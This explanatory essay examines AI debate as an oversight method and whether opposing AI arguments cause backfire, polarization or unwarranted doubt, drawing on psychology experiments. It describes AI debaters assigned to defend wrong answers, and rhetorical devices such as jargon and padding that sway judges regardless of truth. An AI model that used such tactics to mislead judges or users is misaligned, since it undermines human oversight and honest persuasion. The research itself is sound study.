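# Hearing opposing AI arguments: backfire, polarization and manufactured doubt

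## Two AI advocates and one listener: the question and its terms

In AI debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers to the same question, and a person, called the judge, decides which is right. The judge usually knows less about the subject than either system. Researchers first proposed debate as a way to train and supervise AI systems whose work is too difficult for people to check. It might also protect ordinary users from a persuasive AI, since the opposing system has an incentive to point out what the first left out.

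Most people who consult an AI system hear from only one. They ask a chatbot a question, read the answer and decide whether to accept it. Debate researchers call this *consultancy*, where one AI argues for one answer to a judge. They use it as the comparison condition in their experiments, usually with the consultant arguing for the wrong answer half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) draws the parallel with everyday chatbot use.

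### The 2018 proposal

The idea of having two AI systems argue before a human judge goes back to *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), a paper from OpenAI. Developers can train an AI system by having people rate its answers, but this stops working once people can no longer tell a good answer from a bad one. As a remedy, Irving and his colleagues proposed a game in which two agents, each trying only to win, answer a question and take turns making short statements up to a limit. A human judge then decides which agent gave the most true and useful information.

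They illustrate this with a question about where to go on holiday. One agent, Alice, answers Alaska, and the other, Bob, answers Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The exchange ends when one agent expects that nothing it could add would change the judge's mind.

A second example shows why a weak judge might be enough. Suppose Alice claims to have counted all the prime numbers in a range too large for the judge to count. Bob thinks her total is wrong, so he asks her for separate counts of the two halves. If the total is wrong, at least one of the half counts must be wrong too, and Bob names it. Alice splits that half again, and so on, until they disagree about a single number, which the judge can test. A range of a million numbers takes about twenty rounds.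 The judge only has to do some addition and one easy check, and a competent opponent can still expose any false total.

Irving and colleagues generalized this into a theorem. A judge who can only do quick checks, listening to one unopposed AI, can settle problems whose solutions are easy to verify once found (the class NP). With two debaters who play perfectly, the same judge can settle every problem in PSPACE, a class that computer scientists believe to be much larger and that includes perfect play in any board game of reasonable length. They called this an analogy, because human judges are not algorithms and nobody plays perfectly.

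In practice, the proposal depends on the premise that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and it states that whether this holds in any given setting is an empirical question. Its own test was small and involved no people. Two programs saw an image of a handwritten digit. One argued for the true digit and the other for a false one, and they took turns revealing single pixels to a judge, which was also a program. Given six random pixels, the judge named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. When the debaters picked the pixels, the honest one won 88.9% of the time. The proposal acknowledges that a reader could believe in debate about simple pictures and doubt it for complex moral questions. Later theorists also found that an opponent cannot efficiently refute some false arguments, an obstacle that *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) describes.

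In the 2018 design, the agents choose what to argue and may agree. In most trials with human judges since then, the experimenters have assigned the sides, so one AI has to defend the wrong answer however weak its case. This changes what a listener can infer from the mere fact that an AI argues the opposing side.

### What can happen to the listener

Suppose two AI advocates debate whether smoking causes lung cancer in front of a man who doubts that it does. The debate may correct him. It may also make him surer of his view, if he accepts the points that suit him and finds fault with the rest, which psychologists call *biased assimilation*. A woman who rightly believes that smoking causes lung cancer may hear a fluent case on each side, conclude that the question is open, and become unsure of something the evidence supports very well.

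Irving and colleagues anticipated versions of these problems. They asked whether any argument from Bob will persuade the judge otherwise if Alice opens with a falsehood the judge already believes. They also noted that debate is useless if the winning move is to argue that nobody can know anything for certain, and that a debate has failed if every new statement, including the last, changes the judge's mind.

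Telling these outcomes apart requires knowing exactly what changed. A *belief* is what someone takes to be true, for example that smoking causes lung cancer. An *attitude* is how far someone favours or opposes something, such as a higher tax on cigarettes. A smoker can accept every fact about lung cancer and still oppose the tax. *Attitude certainty* is how sure someone is of an attitude. Researchers measure it separately because an argument can leave someone's position unchanged but make them more or less sure of it. People can also be more or less sure of their beliefs. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025), an experiment on how detailed and confident an AI's answers sounded, treats which side people take and how strongly they believe it as separate outcomes.

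A *backfire effect* occurs when a message moves people away from the position it argues for. An argument that leaves the listener's view unchanged has failed to persuade, but it has not backfired.

*Attitude polarization* means that people's attitudes become stronger or more extreme after they encounter opposing or mixed arguments. *A Bayesian Agent-Based Framework for Argument Exchange Across Networks* (2023) traces the word "polarization" to the finding that groups, after talking, tended to shift further in the direction they already leaned, whereas most people now use it to mean two groups moving further apart. *Affective polarization* is dislike of people on the other political side, and it can fall while disagreement about the issues stays the same. *Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (2026) reports both kinds from one experiment, in which people argued about politics with an AI partner.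 Those who argued for the view they already held showed less affective polarization (by 0.33 standard deviations) and less polarization of opinion (by 0.43) than people who wrote an essay without the AI.

Polarization does not prove that somebody reasoned badly. Suppose a drug company publishes a mildly favourable trial of its own product. A reader who trusts the company counts the trial in the drug's favour. A reader who thinks the company hides its bad results may wonder why this was the best it could show, and think less of the drug. *Change My View?* (2026) makes the general point that prior beliefs, including beliefs about how reliable a source is, can send two reasonable people in opposite directions on the same evidence, so more evidence sometimes entrenches a disagreement. In *Bayesian Polarization* (2025), the economist Tuval Danenberg proves that when people learn from public information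 by the rules of probability, their beliefs can move toward opposite extremes on every issue at once, although he also shows that some stronger forms of polarization are inconsistent with rational learning.

*Calibration* is how closely stated confidence matches the rate of being right. Of the claims a well-calibrated person calls 80% likely, about 80% are true. A common summary is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where a true claim counts as 1 and a false one as 0. Lower scores are better. A claim given a 95% probability scores 0.0025 if it is true and 0.9025 if it is false.

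Calibration alone doesn't show whether a listener has learned anything from a debate. In an experiment where half the claims are true, a listener who leaves every debate saying "fifty-fifty" is perfectly calibrated, with a Brier score of 0.25, but she has learned nothing and may have lost knowledge she arrived with. *Justified confidence* is a stricter standard, which requires her confidence in each claim to match the strength of the evidence for it. By that standard, she is wrong to say "fifty-fifty" on whether smoking causes lung cancer.

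A move toward the middle can be good or bad, depending on whether the disagreement is about values or facts. Whether to raise the cigarette tax depends partly on how people weigh health against cost and personal freedom, which no experiment can settle. Someone who moves from fierce to mild support after hearing the other side may simply have learned that the other side has reasons. On whether smoking causes cancer, the same move takes a person further from the truth. This distinction is rough, because some people are surer of a fact than the evidence warrants and should become less confident, and some political attitudes rest on factual beliefs, so doubt about the facts affects those attitudes too. But a study that treats every move toward the middle as open-mindedness will count some losses of knowledge as improvements.

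### How far a rational listener should move

One can work out how much doubt is warranted when an opposing advocate makes a good case. Suppose a listener is 95% sure of a claim, which is odds of 19 to 1. She hears two AI systems debate it and knows that the organizers assigned the sides.

Before either system has argued anything, she knows that one of them will argue against the claim whether or not it is true. She therefore learns nothing from the mere existence of an opposing argument, and her odds stay at 19 to 1. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *The Bottom Line* illustrates the principle with a man hired to sell a box that may or may not contain a diamond. His conclusion is evidence only of which box owner paid him more. Yudkowsky (2007), in *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, adds that a listener has to take account of how the speaker selected what to report. If someone flips a coin ten times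 and reports that flips four, six and nine came up heads, the report could mean almost anything until the listener knows why he picked those three.

How well each side argues can still carry information, if true claims are easier to argue for. Suppose that in debates like this one the side defending the truth looks stronger two times in three. If the side against her claim looks stronger, she has seen something that happens one time in three when the claim is true and two times in three when it is false. That is half as likely under the claim as under its denial, so she halves her odds:

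new odds = 19 × (1/3 ÷ 2/3) = 9.5 to 1, or about 90%.

If the side for her claim looks stronger, she doubles her odds to 38 to 1, about 97%. A clear defeat should lower her confidence by about five percentage points. To fall to 50% after one debate, she would need to believe that the truer side looks stronger 19 times in 20, which would be remarkably reliable. If the truer side looks stronger two times in three, she would need between four and five defeats in a row to reach even odds. Those defeats would also have to be independent, and repeated debates between the same two systems over the same evidence are not.

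The arithmetic can be checked against another of Yudkowsky's rules, quoted by a commenter under *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, that on average people must expect to end exactly as confident as they began. Before the debate, the listener should expect a 65% chance that her side will look stronger, leaving her about 97% confident, and a 35% chance that it won't, leaving her about 90% confident. The average is about 95%, which is where she started. Someone who expects to come away from any two-sided debate less sure than before is breaking this rule.

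The same calculation applies to people who are wrong. A man who is 95% sure of something false gives the truth a 5% chance. If the true side looks stronger to him in a debate, he should raise that to between 9% and 10%. He is still badly mistaken, even though he has reasoned correctly. In one debate in three the false side will look stronger, and then he should become surer of his error. With debates of this quality, a person should change sides after one debate only if they started out less than two-thirds sure. So if few confident people switch sides, that doesn't prove they are closed-minded.

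The argument depends on the two-in-three figure, which is a plausible assumption. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, found that judges were right about COVID-19 claims 70% of the time after a debate, and Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, report 58% on unfamiliar science. Both numbers mix the effect of the debate with what the judges already knew, so neither measures how often the truth looks stronger. Rhetoric can lower that rate. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, found that devices such as jargon and padding moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points toward the side that used them, whether or not that side was right. If the truth looked stronger only half the time, the listener should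 ignore the outcome.

"Stronger" also has to mean stronger than she had reason to expect. Econlib's *The Bayesian Prisoner's Dilemma* advises asking whether each new argument is better or worse than anticipated, and adjusting one's view accordingly. People do some of this without being taught. Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2021), in *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect*, ran a game with 723 participants in which two contestants could see five sticks hidden from the judge, each between one and nine inches long. One contestant was rewarded if the judge decided that the average length was above five inches, the other if the judge decided that it was below. Each could show the judge one stick. If the contestant who wants "long" shows a six-inch stick, that stick on its own is mild evidence for "long". But a contestant with a nine-inch stick would surely have shown it, so the choice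 also suggests that none of the sticks is that long.

Two-thirds of the participants expected contestants to lead with their strongest stick. When these participants saw a weak stick, their average belief in that contestant's side fell to 34.7, on a scale where 50 was neutral. The remaining third had no such expectation and stayed at 50.1. This was a backfire effect, since the weak stick moved people away from the position it supported, but those people were reasoning well.

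Suspicion of advocates can go too far, however. Yudkowsky warns against dismissing every unwelcome argument just because somebody selected it, since the facts in it are still facts. He also thinks two opposed arguers are almost as good as one honest inquirer when there are only two boxes to choose between, but that many real questions have more than two sides.

The calculations set a standard for the listener, but only evidence can show how far actual people depart from it. In the trials by Rahman and colleagues and Carro and colleagues, people judged factual claims and gave their final answers as soon as the debate ended. The results therefore bear directly on correcting factual beliefs, but they cannot show how two-sided argument affects political attitudes, or what happens when one advocate profits from doubt and has years to spread it. Those questions require evidence from psychology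 experiments, social media trials, the tobacco companies' campaign, news coverage, courtrooms and organized public deliberation, and for each source we have to ask how much would carry over to a pair of AI systems.

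## Reading evidence on both sides: from the death-penalty experiment to arguments written by AI

The worry that hearing both sides hardens people's views comes largely from an experiment on 48 Stanford undergraduates. In *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization*, Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979) gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty the same two studies of whether it deters murder. One study found that it does and the other that it doesn't. Afterwards the supporters said they had become more supportive, and the opponents said they had become more opposed. If most people respond to mixed evidence like this, hearing two opposing AI advocates would push people with firm opinions further apart.

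### The death-penalty experiment

Lord and colleagues first surveyed 151 students, then picked 24 supporters and 24 opponents whose answers were strong and consistent. They invented both studies. One compared neighbouring states with and without the death penalty, and the other compared murder rates before and after states adopted it. They varied which method went with which finding from session to session.

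Each student first read a card with only the first study's result and rated, from −8 to 8, how far it had changed their view. A second card described the method and listed criticisms of it. The student rated how well the researchers had done the study and how convincing it was, wrote a short essay explaining the ratings, and rated the change in their view again. They then did the same for the other study.

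When the students had seen only the results, both groups moved in the direction of the evidence. The finding in favour of deterrence moved supporters 1.3 points and opponents 0.4 points toward the death penalty, and the contrary finding moved them 0.7 and 0.9 points away. The groups diverged once they had read the details and the criticisms. Supporters rated the quality of the pro-deterrence study 1.5 and that of the other study −1.6, while opponents rated them −2.1 and −0.3. By the end, supporters reported a total shift of 1.5 points toward the death penalty, and opponents 1.7 points away from it.

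Lord and colleagues attributed this to biased assimilation, which works roughly as follows. A supporter reads that murder fell in states that adopted the death penalty. She expected that, so she looks no further. Then she reads that murder rose in other states. That surprises her, so she looks for flaws in the study and finds some listed on the card. She now remembers one sound study on her side and one botched study on the other, concludes that the evidence favours her view, and becomes surer than before. An opponent does the same with the studies swapped. This can happen without anyone lying or ignoring evidence, because every study has flaws and readers can look harder for them in some studies than in others.

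The ratings are good evidence of the uneven scrutiny. Researchers have spent more than forty years arguing about whether people then become more extreme.

### Asking people how much they changed

Lord and colleagues asked the students how much their opinions had changed, rather than comparing them before and after. A student who has just written an essay on why the opposing study is bad may well feel more convinced, and say so, without having changed position.

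Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993), in *The Attitude Polarization Phenomenon*, ran four further studies. Biased assimilation was common and went along with the attitude change participants reported, but the researchers found no polarization when they measured attitudes directly. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, concluded that genuine polarization occurs after people read mixed evidence, but infrequently. They distinguished it from a similar-looking change, in which a neutral person settles on a moderate position after thinking about the question.

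Taber and Lodge (2006), in *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs*, suspected that the failed replications had used arguments too dull to provoke anyone. They also thought a single question could not detect a shift among people already near the end of the scale. So they took arguments from campaign groups, including the National Rifle Association and the NAACP, and measured attitudes with six questions before and after participants read them. In two experiments, with 126 and 136 students at Stony Brook University, each student was told to be even-handed and rated the strength of four arguments for and four against either gun control or affirmative action.

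Students with strong views, and those who knew most about politics, rated the arguments on their own side as stronger and spent 25 to 50% longer on the opposing ones. When the second group wrote down their thoughts, their comments on opposing arguments were almost entirely critical.

Taber and Lodge then fitted a line relating each student's position after reading to the position before. A slope of 1 means people kept their positions, and a slope above 1 means both sides became more extreme. Among students with the strongest views, the slope was 1.30 for affirmative action and 1.21 for gun control. Among those with weak views, it was 1.02 and 0.91, neither reliably different from 1. Each of these groups had only about 40 students, and the gun-control result met only a loose standard of statistical significance. Everyone also read both sides, so there was no comparison group. Still, noise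 alone is not a good explanation, because careless or random answers would normally pull the slope below 1.

Guess and Coppock (2018), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, added the missing comparison. They adapted the 1979 materials and recruited 683 people online who clearly supported or opposed the death penalty. Each person read a randomly assigned pair of reports that favoured deterrence, went against it, were inconclusive, or were some combination of these.

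Guess and Coppock reproduced the old result among the 118 people who read one report on each side. Supporters said they had moved 2.6 points toward the death penalty, and opponents said they had moved 3.1 points away. But when groups were compared, both supporters and opponents believed in deterrence about one point more, on a seven-point scale, if they had read two reports in favour of it rather than two against it. Their attitudes toward the death penalty itself also moved in the direction of the evidence, but less, by 0.68 points among supporters and 0.22 among opponents. Mixed reports did not drive the two sides apart. Supporters and opponents who read them both believed in deterrence about 0.3 points more than those who read two inconclusive reports, although only the opponents' difference was statistically significant. So opponents said the mixed reports had pushed them away from the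 death penalty, but the reports had, if anything, slightly strengthened their belief that it deters murder.

Guess and Coppock ran two other experiments. One tested 2,122 Americans on gun control about ten days after the 2016 mass shooting in Orlando. The information barely moved a combined measure of policy opinions, but evidence against gun control reduced support for stricter laws by 7 or 8 percentage points among people who favoured them. The other showed 1,170 people videos about the minimum wage. Supporters of a higher minimum who watched two videos against it wanted a minimum $1.70 lower than supporters who watched one video on each side. Across the three experiments, opinions moved in the direction of the information in 23 of 24 estimates.

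Averages can hide a minority whose opinions moved the other way, as Guess and Coppock acknowledge. In the minimum-wage experiment, opinions were more spread out among people who watched one particular pair of opposing videos than among people who watched neutral ones. Some viewers may have reacted against the arguments, or some may have moved further than others, and we can't tell which from the spread alone.

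### Reasonable readers who move apart

The uneven ratings in the death-penalty experiment don't by themselves show bad reasoning. Suppose a reader is 80% sure that the death penalty deters murder. Well-run studies usually get the right answer, so when a study contradicts her, she has some reason to suspect it was badly run, and it is fair for her to rate it lower. But she can't then count that suspicion as further support for her view, because it came from her view. If two studies look equally good on paper and disagree, they cancel out, and she should stay 80% sure.

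Mixed evidence can push two careful readers apart only if they bring different assumptions to it, as the two readers of the drug company's trial did. Suppose one study finds less murder in states with the death penalty and another finds more. One reader assumes that states adopt the penalty because they are violent. She expects those states to have more murder whether or not the penalty deters, so a finding of less murder impresses her. She thinks a study would find less murder 30% of the time if the penalty deters and 10% of the time if it doesn't. The other reader assumes that states with the death penalty also spend more on police and would have less murder anyway. He thinks a study would find less murder 90% of the time if the penalty deters and 70% of the time if it doesn't.

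Each of them now multiplies the odds that the penalty deters by one ratio for each study:

her odds: × (30/10) × (70/90) = × 2.33

his odds: × (90/70) × (10/30) = × 0.43

If she starts at 60% and he starts at 40%, they end at 78% and 22%. Both have followed the rules of probability, but their assumptions about the states can't both be right. Those assumptions may also explain why they disagreed to begin with, since each has been using their own to interpret evidence for years.

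Benoît and Dubra (2016), in *A Theory of Rational Attitude Polarization*, argue that polarization of the kind Lord and colleagues reported is consistent with an unbiased evaluation of the evidence. Taber and Lodge accepted that people may reasonably give weight to an opinion they have thought about carefully, especially when the new information comes from political opponents, but they objected to distorting every new fact until it fits that opinion.

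In an AI debate, an advocate can argue about a reader's assumptions as well as about the studies. If the two readers disagree about why states adopt the death penalty, more studies of murder rates may only push them further apart, but evidence on why states adopt it could bring their views closer together. The invented reports of 1979 could not do this because they could not be tailored to each reader's assumptions.

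### The correction that backfired

A backfire effect on a question of fact would be more alarming than one on the death penalty, where people can disagree because their values differ. Nyhan and Reifler (2010) reported one in *When Corrections Fail*. In autumn 2005 they gave 130 students at a Catholic university in the American Midwest a mock news story in which President Bush defended the Iraq war. Some versions added a correction, which said an official report had found that Iraq had no stockpiles of weapons of mass destruction before the invasion. Among conservatives, 32% of those who read the story without the correction agreed that Iraq had had such weapons, against 64% of those who read it with the correction. Among everyone else, agreement fell from 22% to 13%.

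Nyhan and Reifler thought that people who argue hard against unwelcome information end up with more reasons for their original belief. The mechanism is plausible, but the famous result rests on 33 conservatives. If they were split about evenly between the two versions, the gap between the groups is about five students.

The following spring Nyhan and Reifler tried three corrections on 197 students. One addressed the claim that the Bush tax cuts had raised government revenue, and it backfired among the 60 conservatives, whose agreement with the claim went from 36% to 67%. Another addressed the claim that Bush had banned stem cell research. Moderates and conservatives accepted this correction, but liberals, who were most likely to believe the claim, did not change their minds. The third repeated the correction about Iraq's weapons with simpler wording, and this time conservatives who read it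 became less likely to believe that Iraq had the weapons.

Wood and Porter (2017), in *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, then looked for more cases. In five experiments with more than 10,100 people, they corrected politicians' claims on 52 issues and found no correction that triggered a backfire. They chose issues that each side cares about, contradicting Donald Trump on crime by undocumented immigrants, for example, and Hillary Clinton on gun violence. Mind Hacks' blog post *The backfire effect is elusive* (2018) reports that corrections significantly shifted beliefs on 85% of issues among liberals, 96% among moderates and 83% among conservatives. Poynter (2016) reported that at an earlier stage, with 8,100 people and 36 issues, Wood and Porter had found a single backfire, again on Iraq's weapons.

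Most other attempts to reproduce the backfire effect also failed, including a 2020 study of fact-checking by Nyhan and Reifler themselves, with Wood and Porter. In a review that same year, Swire-Thompson, DeGutis and Lazer left open whether the effect is hard to produce in large groups, depends on very particular claims, situations or people, or does not exist. The evidence does not settle which is true, but it is enough to reject the common advice that correcting someone's facts is likely to make matters worse.

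### Arguments against the views people hold most strongly

The older findings could still be right if people fight back only over the issues they care about most, because researchers chose the topics in most of these experiments. Nyhan and Reifler saw a hint of this in 2006, when the Iraq correction failed among conservatives who called Iraq the country's most important problem, but only eight people were in that group.

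Velez and Liu (2024) tested this in *Confronting Core Issues*. They asked people to describe, in their own words, a political issue they cared deeply about and their position on it. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 turned each answer into a statement that the person could agree or disagree with on a seven-point scale, and then wrote arguments about it. People named 66 topics, none of which accounted for more than a quarter of the answers. More than three-quarters of participants in the second experiment said they had held their view for over four years.

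The first experiment had 1,782 usable participants. Some read four short arguments for their own view, some read four *counter-attitudinal arguments* (arguments against a view the reader holds), and some read two of each. They wrote down their thoughts on each argument. Velez and Liu told half of the participants to concentrate on the truth of each statement. They told the other half not to worry about accuracy, hoping this would bring out partisan reasoning.

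No group's position polarized. Differences in how strongly people held their view were under 0.03 points on the seven-point scale. Among people told not to worry about accuracy, those who read mixed arguments were 0.88 points out of 100 less certain than those who read only supporting arguments. People still scrutinized the arguments unevenly, and about 9% of responses to supporting arguments were disparaging, compared with 25% when all the arguments opposed their view. So people did much of what Lord and colleagues described without becoming more extreme.

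Velez and Liu doubted their own result, because people might repeat an answer they had given a few minutes earlier. In the second experiment, they waited a week between the first questions and the arguments, and measured certainty with seven questions. They again found no polarization among the 1,137 people with usable arguments on their main issue. Among those told to aim for accuracy, people who read mixed arguments were 0.18 points less certain, on a nine-point scale, than those who read only supporting ones, and people who read only opposing arguments were 0.17 points less certain. These differences are small, and a further analysis found that they came from people who had read opposing arguments becoming less sure, rather than from the others becoming surer.

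Both experiments had a ceiling problem. In the first, average certainty was 97 out of 100 before anyone read anything, and 71% of people chose the maximum. Someone who starts at 100 can't report becoming more certain, so a scale like this detects moderation more easily than polarization.

The short arguments may also have been too mild. For the third experiment, Velez and Liu had a newer model, GPT-3.5, write a paragraph that passionately disagreed with the person but stayed civil. Some of the 2,000 people recruited read this paragraph, and the rest read an unrelated news-style text. The rebuttal reduced how strongly people held their position by 0.51 points on the seven-point scale, or about a quarter of a standard deviation. That is a sizeable effect for one paragraph on an issue people had chosen because they cared about it. The effect was larger among people who knew more about politics,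 whereas in Taber and Lodge's study the students who knew most had polarized. The main measure of certainty didn't change on average, though some people may have lost certainty while others gained it by successfully resisting the argument.

To deal with the ceiling, Velez and Liu tested four new measures on 338 people and kept two. *Attitude defence* measures how willing someone is to defend their position in settings like a public interview or a campus speech. *Attitude extremity* measures how large a downside they would accept for it. Only 13% of people scored the maximum on the first, and fewer than 1% on the second.

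In the fourth experiment, with 2,017 people, the researchers asked the model to write emotionally charged paragraphs attacking what each person had said. Someone who wanted free public college read that the idea was absurd and that it was time to stop expecting handouts. People who read the attack scored 0.19 points higher on defence and 0.18 points higher on extremity than people who read an unrelated text. The attack produced both attitude polarization and a backfire effect.

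The fifth experiment, with 1,922 people, compared civil and hostile arguments. Hostile arguments again raised extremity, by 0.20 points, but did not affect defence. Civil arguments lowered defence by 0.22 points and raised extremity by 0.09, an increase too small to distinguish from chance. Velez and Liu conclude that vitriol is what polarizes. That seems a fair summary, but the conclusion is less secure than it sounds. The effect of hostility on defence did not repeat, and the gap between 0.20 and 0.09 is only about one and a half times the standard error of either figure (0.07). The finding that civil arguments don't generally harden people's views has stronger support, since it held in four experiments and agrees with Guess and Coppock.

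### What civil AI advocates could expect

Two AI advocates who argue civilly about a political question would probably leave most listeners' views about the same or slightly less firm, though the evidence doesn't match that situation exactly. In Velez and Liu's experiments, people who read both sides read only single sentences, people who read full paragraphs read only the opposing side, and nobody read two developed cases that answered each other. Participants could not choose which side to read. This matters because when Taber and Lodge let their students choose, the most knowledgeable picked arguments from like-minded groups 70 to 75% of the time. A debate between two assigned advocates removes that choice, as long as the listener stays for both.

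Developers can control an AI advocate's tone, and they would have a reason to, since an advocate that insulted listeners would strengthen the view it was trying to change.

Uneven scrutiny is harder to remove, because it affects the listener's judgement of who won. Consider again a listener who is 95% sure of a claim, in debates where the truth looks stronger to an impartial judge two times in three. Suppose that half of the debates her side should lose look to her like wins. Her side then looks stronger to her in five debates out of six if her claim is true, and in four out of six if it is false. A win should therefore raise her odds by only a quarter. If she believes she is being fair, she will double them instead, and on average she will come out of a debate a little over 96% sure. This drift toward overconfidence is small, but it happens whether she is right or wrong, and listening to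 more debates would not correct it.

The evidence for the backfire effect has weakened, which is good news for correcting mistakes but also suggests that people are less protected against misleading arguments. Participants in Guess and Coppock's death-penalty experiment changed their beliefs by a full point in response to made-up research, and supporters and opponents moved by about the same amount. People who are open to a civil argument against a false belief are likely to be open to one against a true belief, so an AI assigned to argue the wrong side of a factual question may well be somewhat persuasive.

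## More certain after resisting an argument: the Tormala and Petty experiments

In *What Doesn't Kill Me Makes Me Stronger* (2002), the psychologists Zakary Tormala and Richard Petty reported that people who resisted a persuasive message became more certain of their attitude, even though the attitude had not changed. If the same thing happens when people argue with an AI, a debate that fails to change a mistaken view could make it harder to correct.

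### The exam experiments

Tormala and Petty needed an argument that students would want to reject. They told undergraduates that their university might require final-year students to pass a comprehensive exam before graduating. They said they were collecting reactions on the university's behalf and wanted a list of counterarguments. The students then read a message in favour of the exam. Its arguments were that grades would improve, graduates would earn higher starting salaries, the university would be joining a national trend, and students could compare their scores with those at other universities. After writing their counterarguments, the students rated their attitude to the exam and how certain they were of that attitude.

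In *Resisting Persuasion and Attitude Certainty*, Tormala and Petty (2004) describe introducing the same message to students in two ways. They told some students that it contained the university's strongest arguments, and others that it contained weak arguments because the researchers wanted reactions to all kinds of points. A control group heard about the proposed exam, read an unrelated article and wrote no counterarguments.

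In the first experiment, the three groups' average attitudes were nearly the same, between 4.82 and 5.03, so the message had not persuaded people whether its arguments were described as strong or weak. Certainty averaged 6.16 among students who thought they had read strong arguments and 5.10 in the control group, a gap of more than half a standard deviation. Students who thought they had read weak arguments averaged 4.33, which was not reliably different from the control group. The gap was smaller in the second experiment, where certainty averaged 5.39 among students who thought the arguments were strong, 4.78 among those who thought they were weak, and 4.83 in the control group.

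The students who became more certain also had attitudes that predicted their voting intentions better and were harder to change. In the second experiment, Tormala and Petty asked students how they would vote if the exam were put to a vote. The correlation between attitude and voting intention was 0.89 in the "strong" group, 0.72 in the "weak" group and 0.68 in the control group. In another experiment, about fifteen minutes after the first message, students read a second one with new arguments for the exam. Those who thought they had resisted a strong first message did not change their attitudes significantly, while the "weak" group changed theirs as much as the control group did.

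Earlier research had already linked certainty to behaviour and to later resistance. Fazio and Zanna (1978) asked people how they felt about psychology experiments and then invited them to volunteer for some. Attitudes predicted volunteering better among people who were surer of them. Bassili (1996) telephoned people about three issues and then challenged their answers, and the surer they were, the less they changed. However, *A new look at the consequences of attitude certainty* (2008) proposes that certainty amplifies whatever effect an attitude already has, so it may not always make a view firmer. Someone who is sure she has mixed feelings, for example, could be easier to persuade than someone who has mixed feelings but is less sure of them.

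The exam experiments differ from ordinary arguments. The researchers told the students to argue back, and the exam was a new proposal, so the students were defending a first reaction rather than a long-held conviction. Also, "resisted" means only that the group averages matched, so some students could have moved toward the exam while others moved away.

### From holding out to being right

The students' counterarguments did not differ between groups in number, quality or focus, so Tormala and Petty concluded that the label had changed what students inferred from their own resistance. On their account, a student judges how strong an attack on her view is, then notices that she answered it well and still holds the view. If the arguments seemed strong, the obvious explanation is that her view is correct, since strong arguments should have changed a mistaken one. If they seemed weak, another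 explanation is that they could not have persuaded anyone.

This reasoning is sound only if the person really would have given up a false view. Take again the listener who is 95% sure of a claim, or 19 to 1. She hears a strong case against it and doesn't budge. Suppose she would hold out 95% of the time if the claim were true. If she would hold out only half the time if it were false, then her odds should nearly double:

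new odds = 19 × (0.95 ÷ 0.50) = 36 to 1, or about 97%.

But confident people seldom abandon a belief after one argument, whether or not the belief is true. If she would hold out 85% of the time even when wrong, she should multiply her odds by only 1.1, which leaves her confidence between 95% and 96%. If she would hold out every time, right or wrong, her confidence should not change.

The "strong" label might also raise certainty because students who think little of the best arguments the university could find may conclude that the case for the exam is probably poor. The judges in the stick game reasoned this way about a contestant's best stick. But Tormala and Petty's other results favour their own explanation. Students found the message more compelling when the researchers had called it strong, so they weren't simply unimpressed by it. They also felt that they had resisted it more successfully,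 and in one experiment this feeling accounted statistically for the effect on certainty. When the researchers led students to believe that they had not resisted, certainty did not rise.

### When certainty rises, stays the same or falls

The gain in certainty depends on the source of the message as well as its apparent strength. In two later experiments, Tormala and Petty found that people who argued against a message became more certain if it came from an expert, but not if it came from someone with little expertise. The increase appeared mainly in people who were thinking hard about the message.

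People can also lose certainty while keeping their attitude. Tormala and Petty repeated the exam study, measuring attitude and certainty both before and after the message. A computer then told students at random that their counterarguments were strong or weak compared with those of other students. Attitudes did not change in either group. But the students who thought they had argued badly became less certain, and their attitude no longer reliably predicted how many phone calls they would make to tell other students about the exam's benefits. In further experiments, people who thought they had resisted badly were also easier to persuade the next time.

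Praise for their counterarguments did not make students more certain. They had started at about 7 on a nine-point scale, which left little room for an increase, and the message mixed strong and weak points.

Rucker and Petty, whose studies Tormala and Petty summarize, gave people an extremely compelling message. People who tried to argue against it but were persuaded anyway were more certain of their new attitude than people whose attitudes changed just as much after they considered the message more objectively. The first group had more reason to think the message was right because they had done their best to refute it.

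Researchers at Iowa State University tested the effect of the label on new topics in *Resistance strategies and attitude certainty in persuasion* (2023). In their first experiment, 241 students who favoured drug tests for welfare recipients read three arguments against them, described to the students as either the strongest or the weakest available. The students wrote down their thoughts, and a computer scored everyone 9 out of 10. The researchers told half the students that the score measured how well they had refuted the message, and the other half that it measured how well their thoughts supported their own opinion. In the first group, certainty averaged 7.0 after "strong" arguments and 6.1 after "weak" ones. In the second group, the label made no difference. A second experiment, with 287 students and a proposal for students to work for their university, found the same pattern.

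These results fit the idea that people become more certain only if they believe they have beaten the argument, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. The researchers report an effect of 0.53 standard deviations in both experiments, but the averages and spreads in the second imply about 0.34. Neither experiment had a group that read no message, so the "weak" label may have lowered certainty instead of the "strong" label raising it.

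Outside the laboratory, the rise in certainty is harder to find. Vitriol, Lavine and Borgida, in *Meta-Cognition and Resistance to Political Persuasion*, followed 295 students through the 2012 American presidential campaign and showed each an attack on Barack Obama or Mitt Romney. Students who knew and cared little about politics lost some certainty about their vote after reading an attack on their own candidate. Politically engaged students wrote more counterarguments, but their certainty did not change. The difference between the two groups is itself uncertain, since it was significant only in a one-tailed test and its confidence interval included zero. Velez and Liu's participants, who were defending issues they cared deeply about, did not become more certain either, though many had started at the top of the scale. The rise may therefore be limited to views that people hold with moderate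 certainty, or to cases where somebody tells them that the attack was strong.

### How people receive opposing arguments from AI

Tormala later studied opposing arguments attributed to AI. *Receptive to AI* (Lu, Tormala and Duhachek, 2025) describes four preregistered experiments. Their samples total 2,100 people, though the later journal article gives 2,061. Each participant read a message against their own position on universal healthcare, vaccination or gun control. Within each experiment everyone read the same text, but the researchers told some participants that it came from an AI system and the others that it came from a human.

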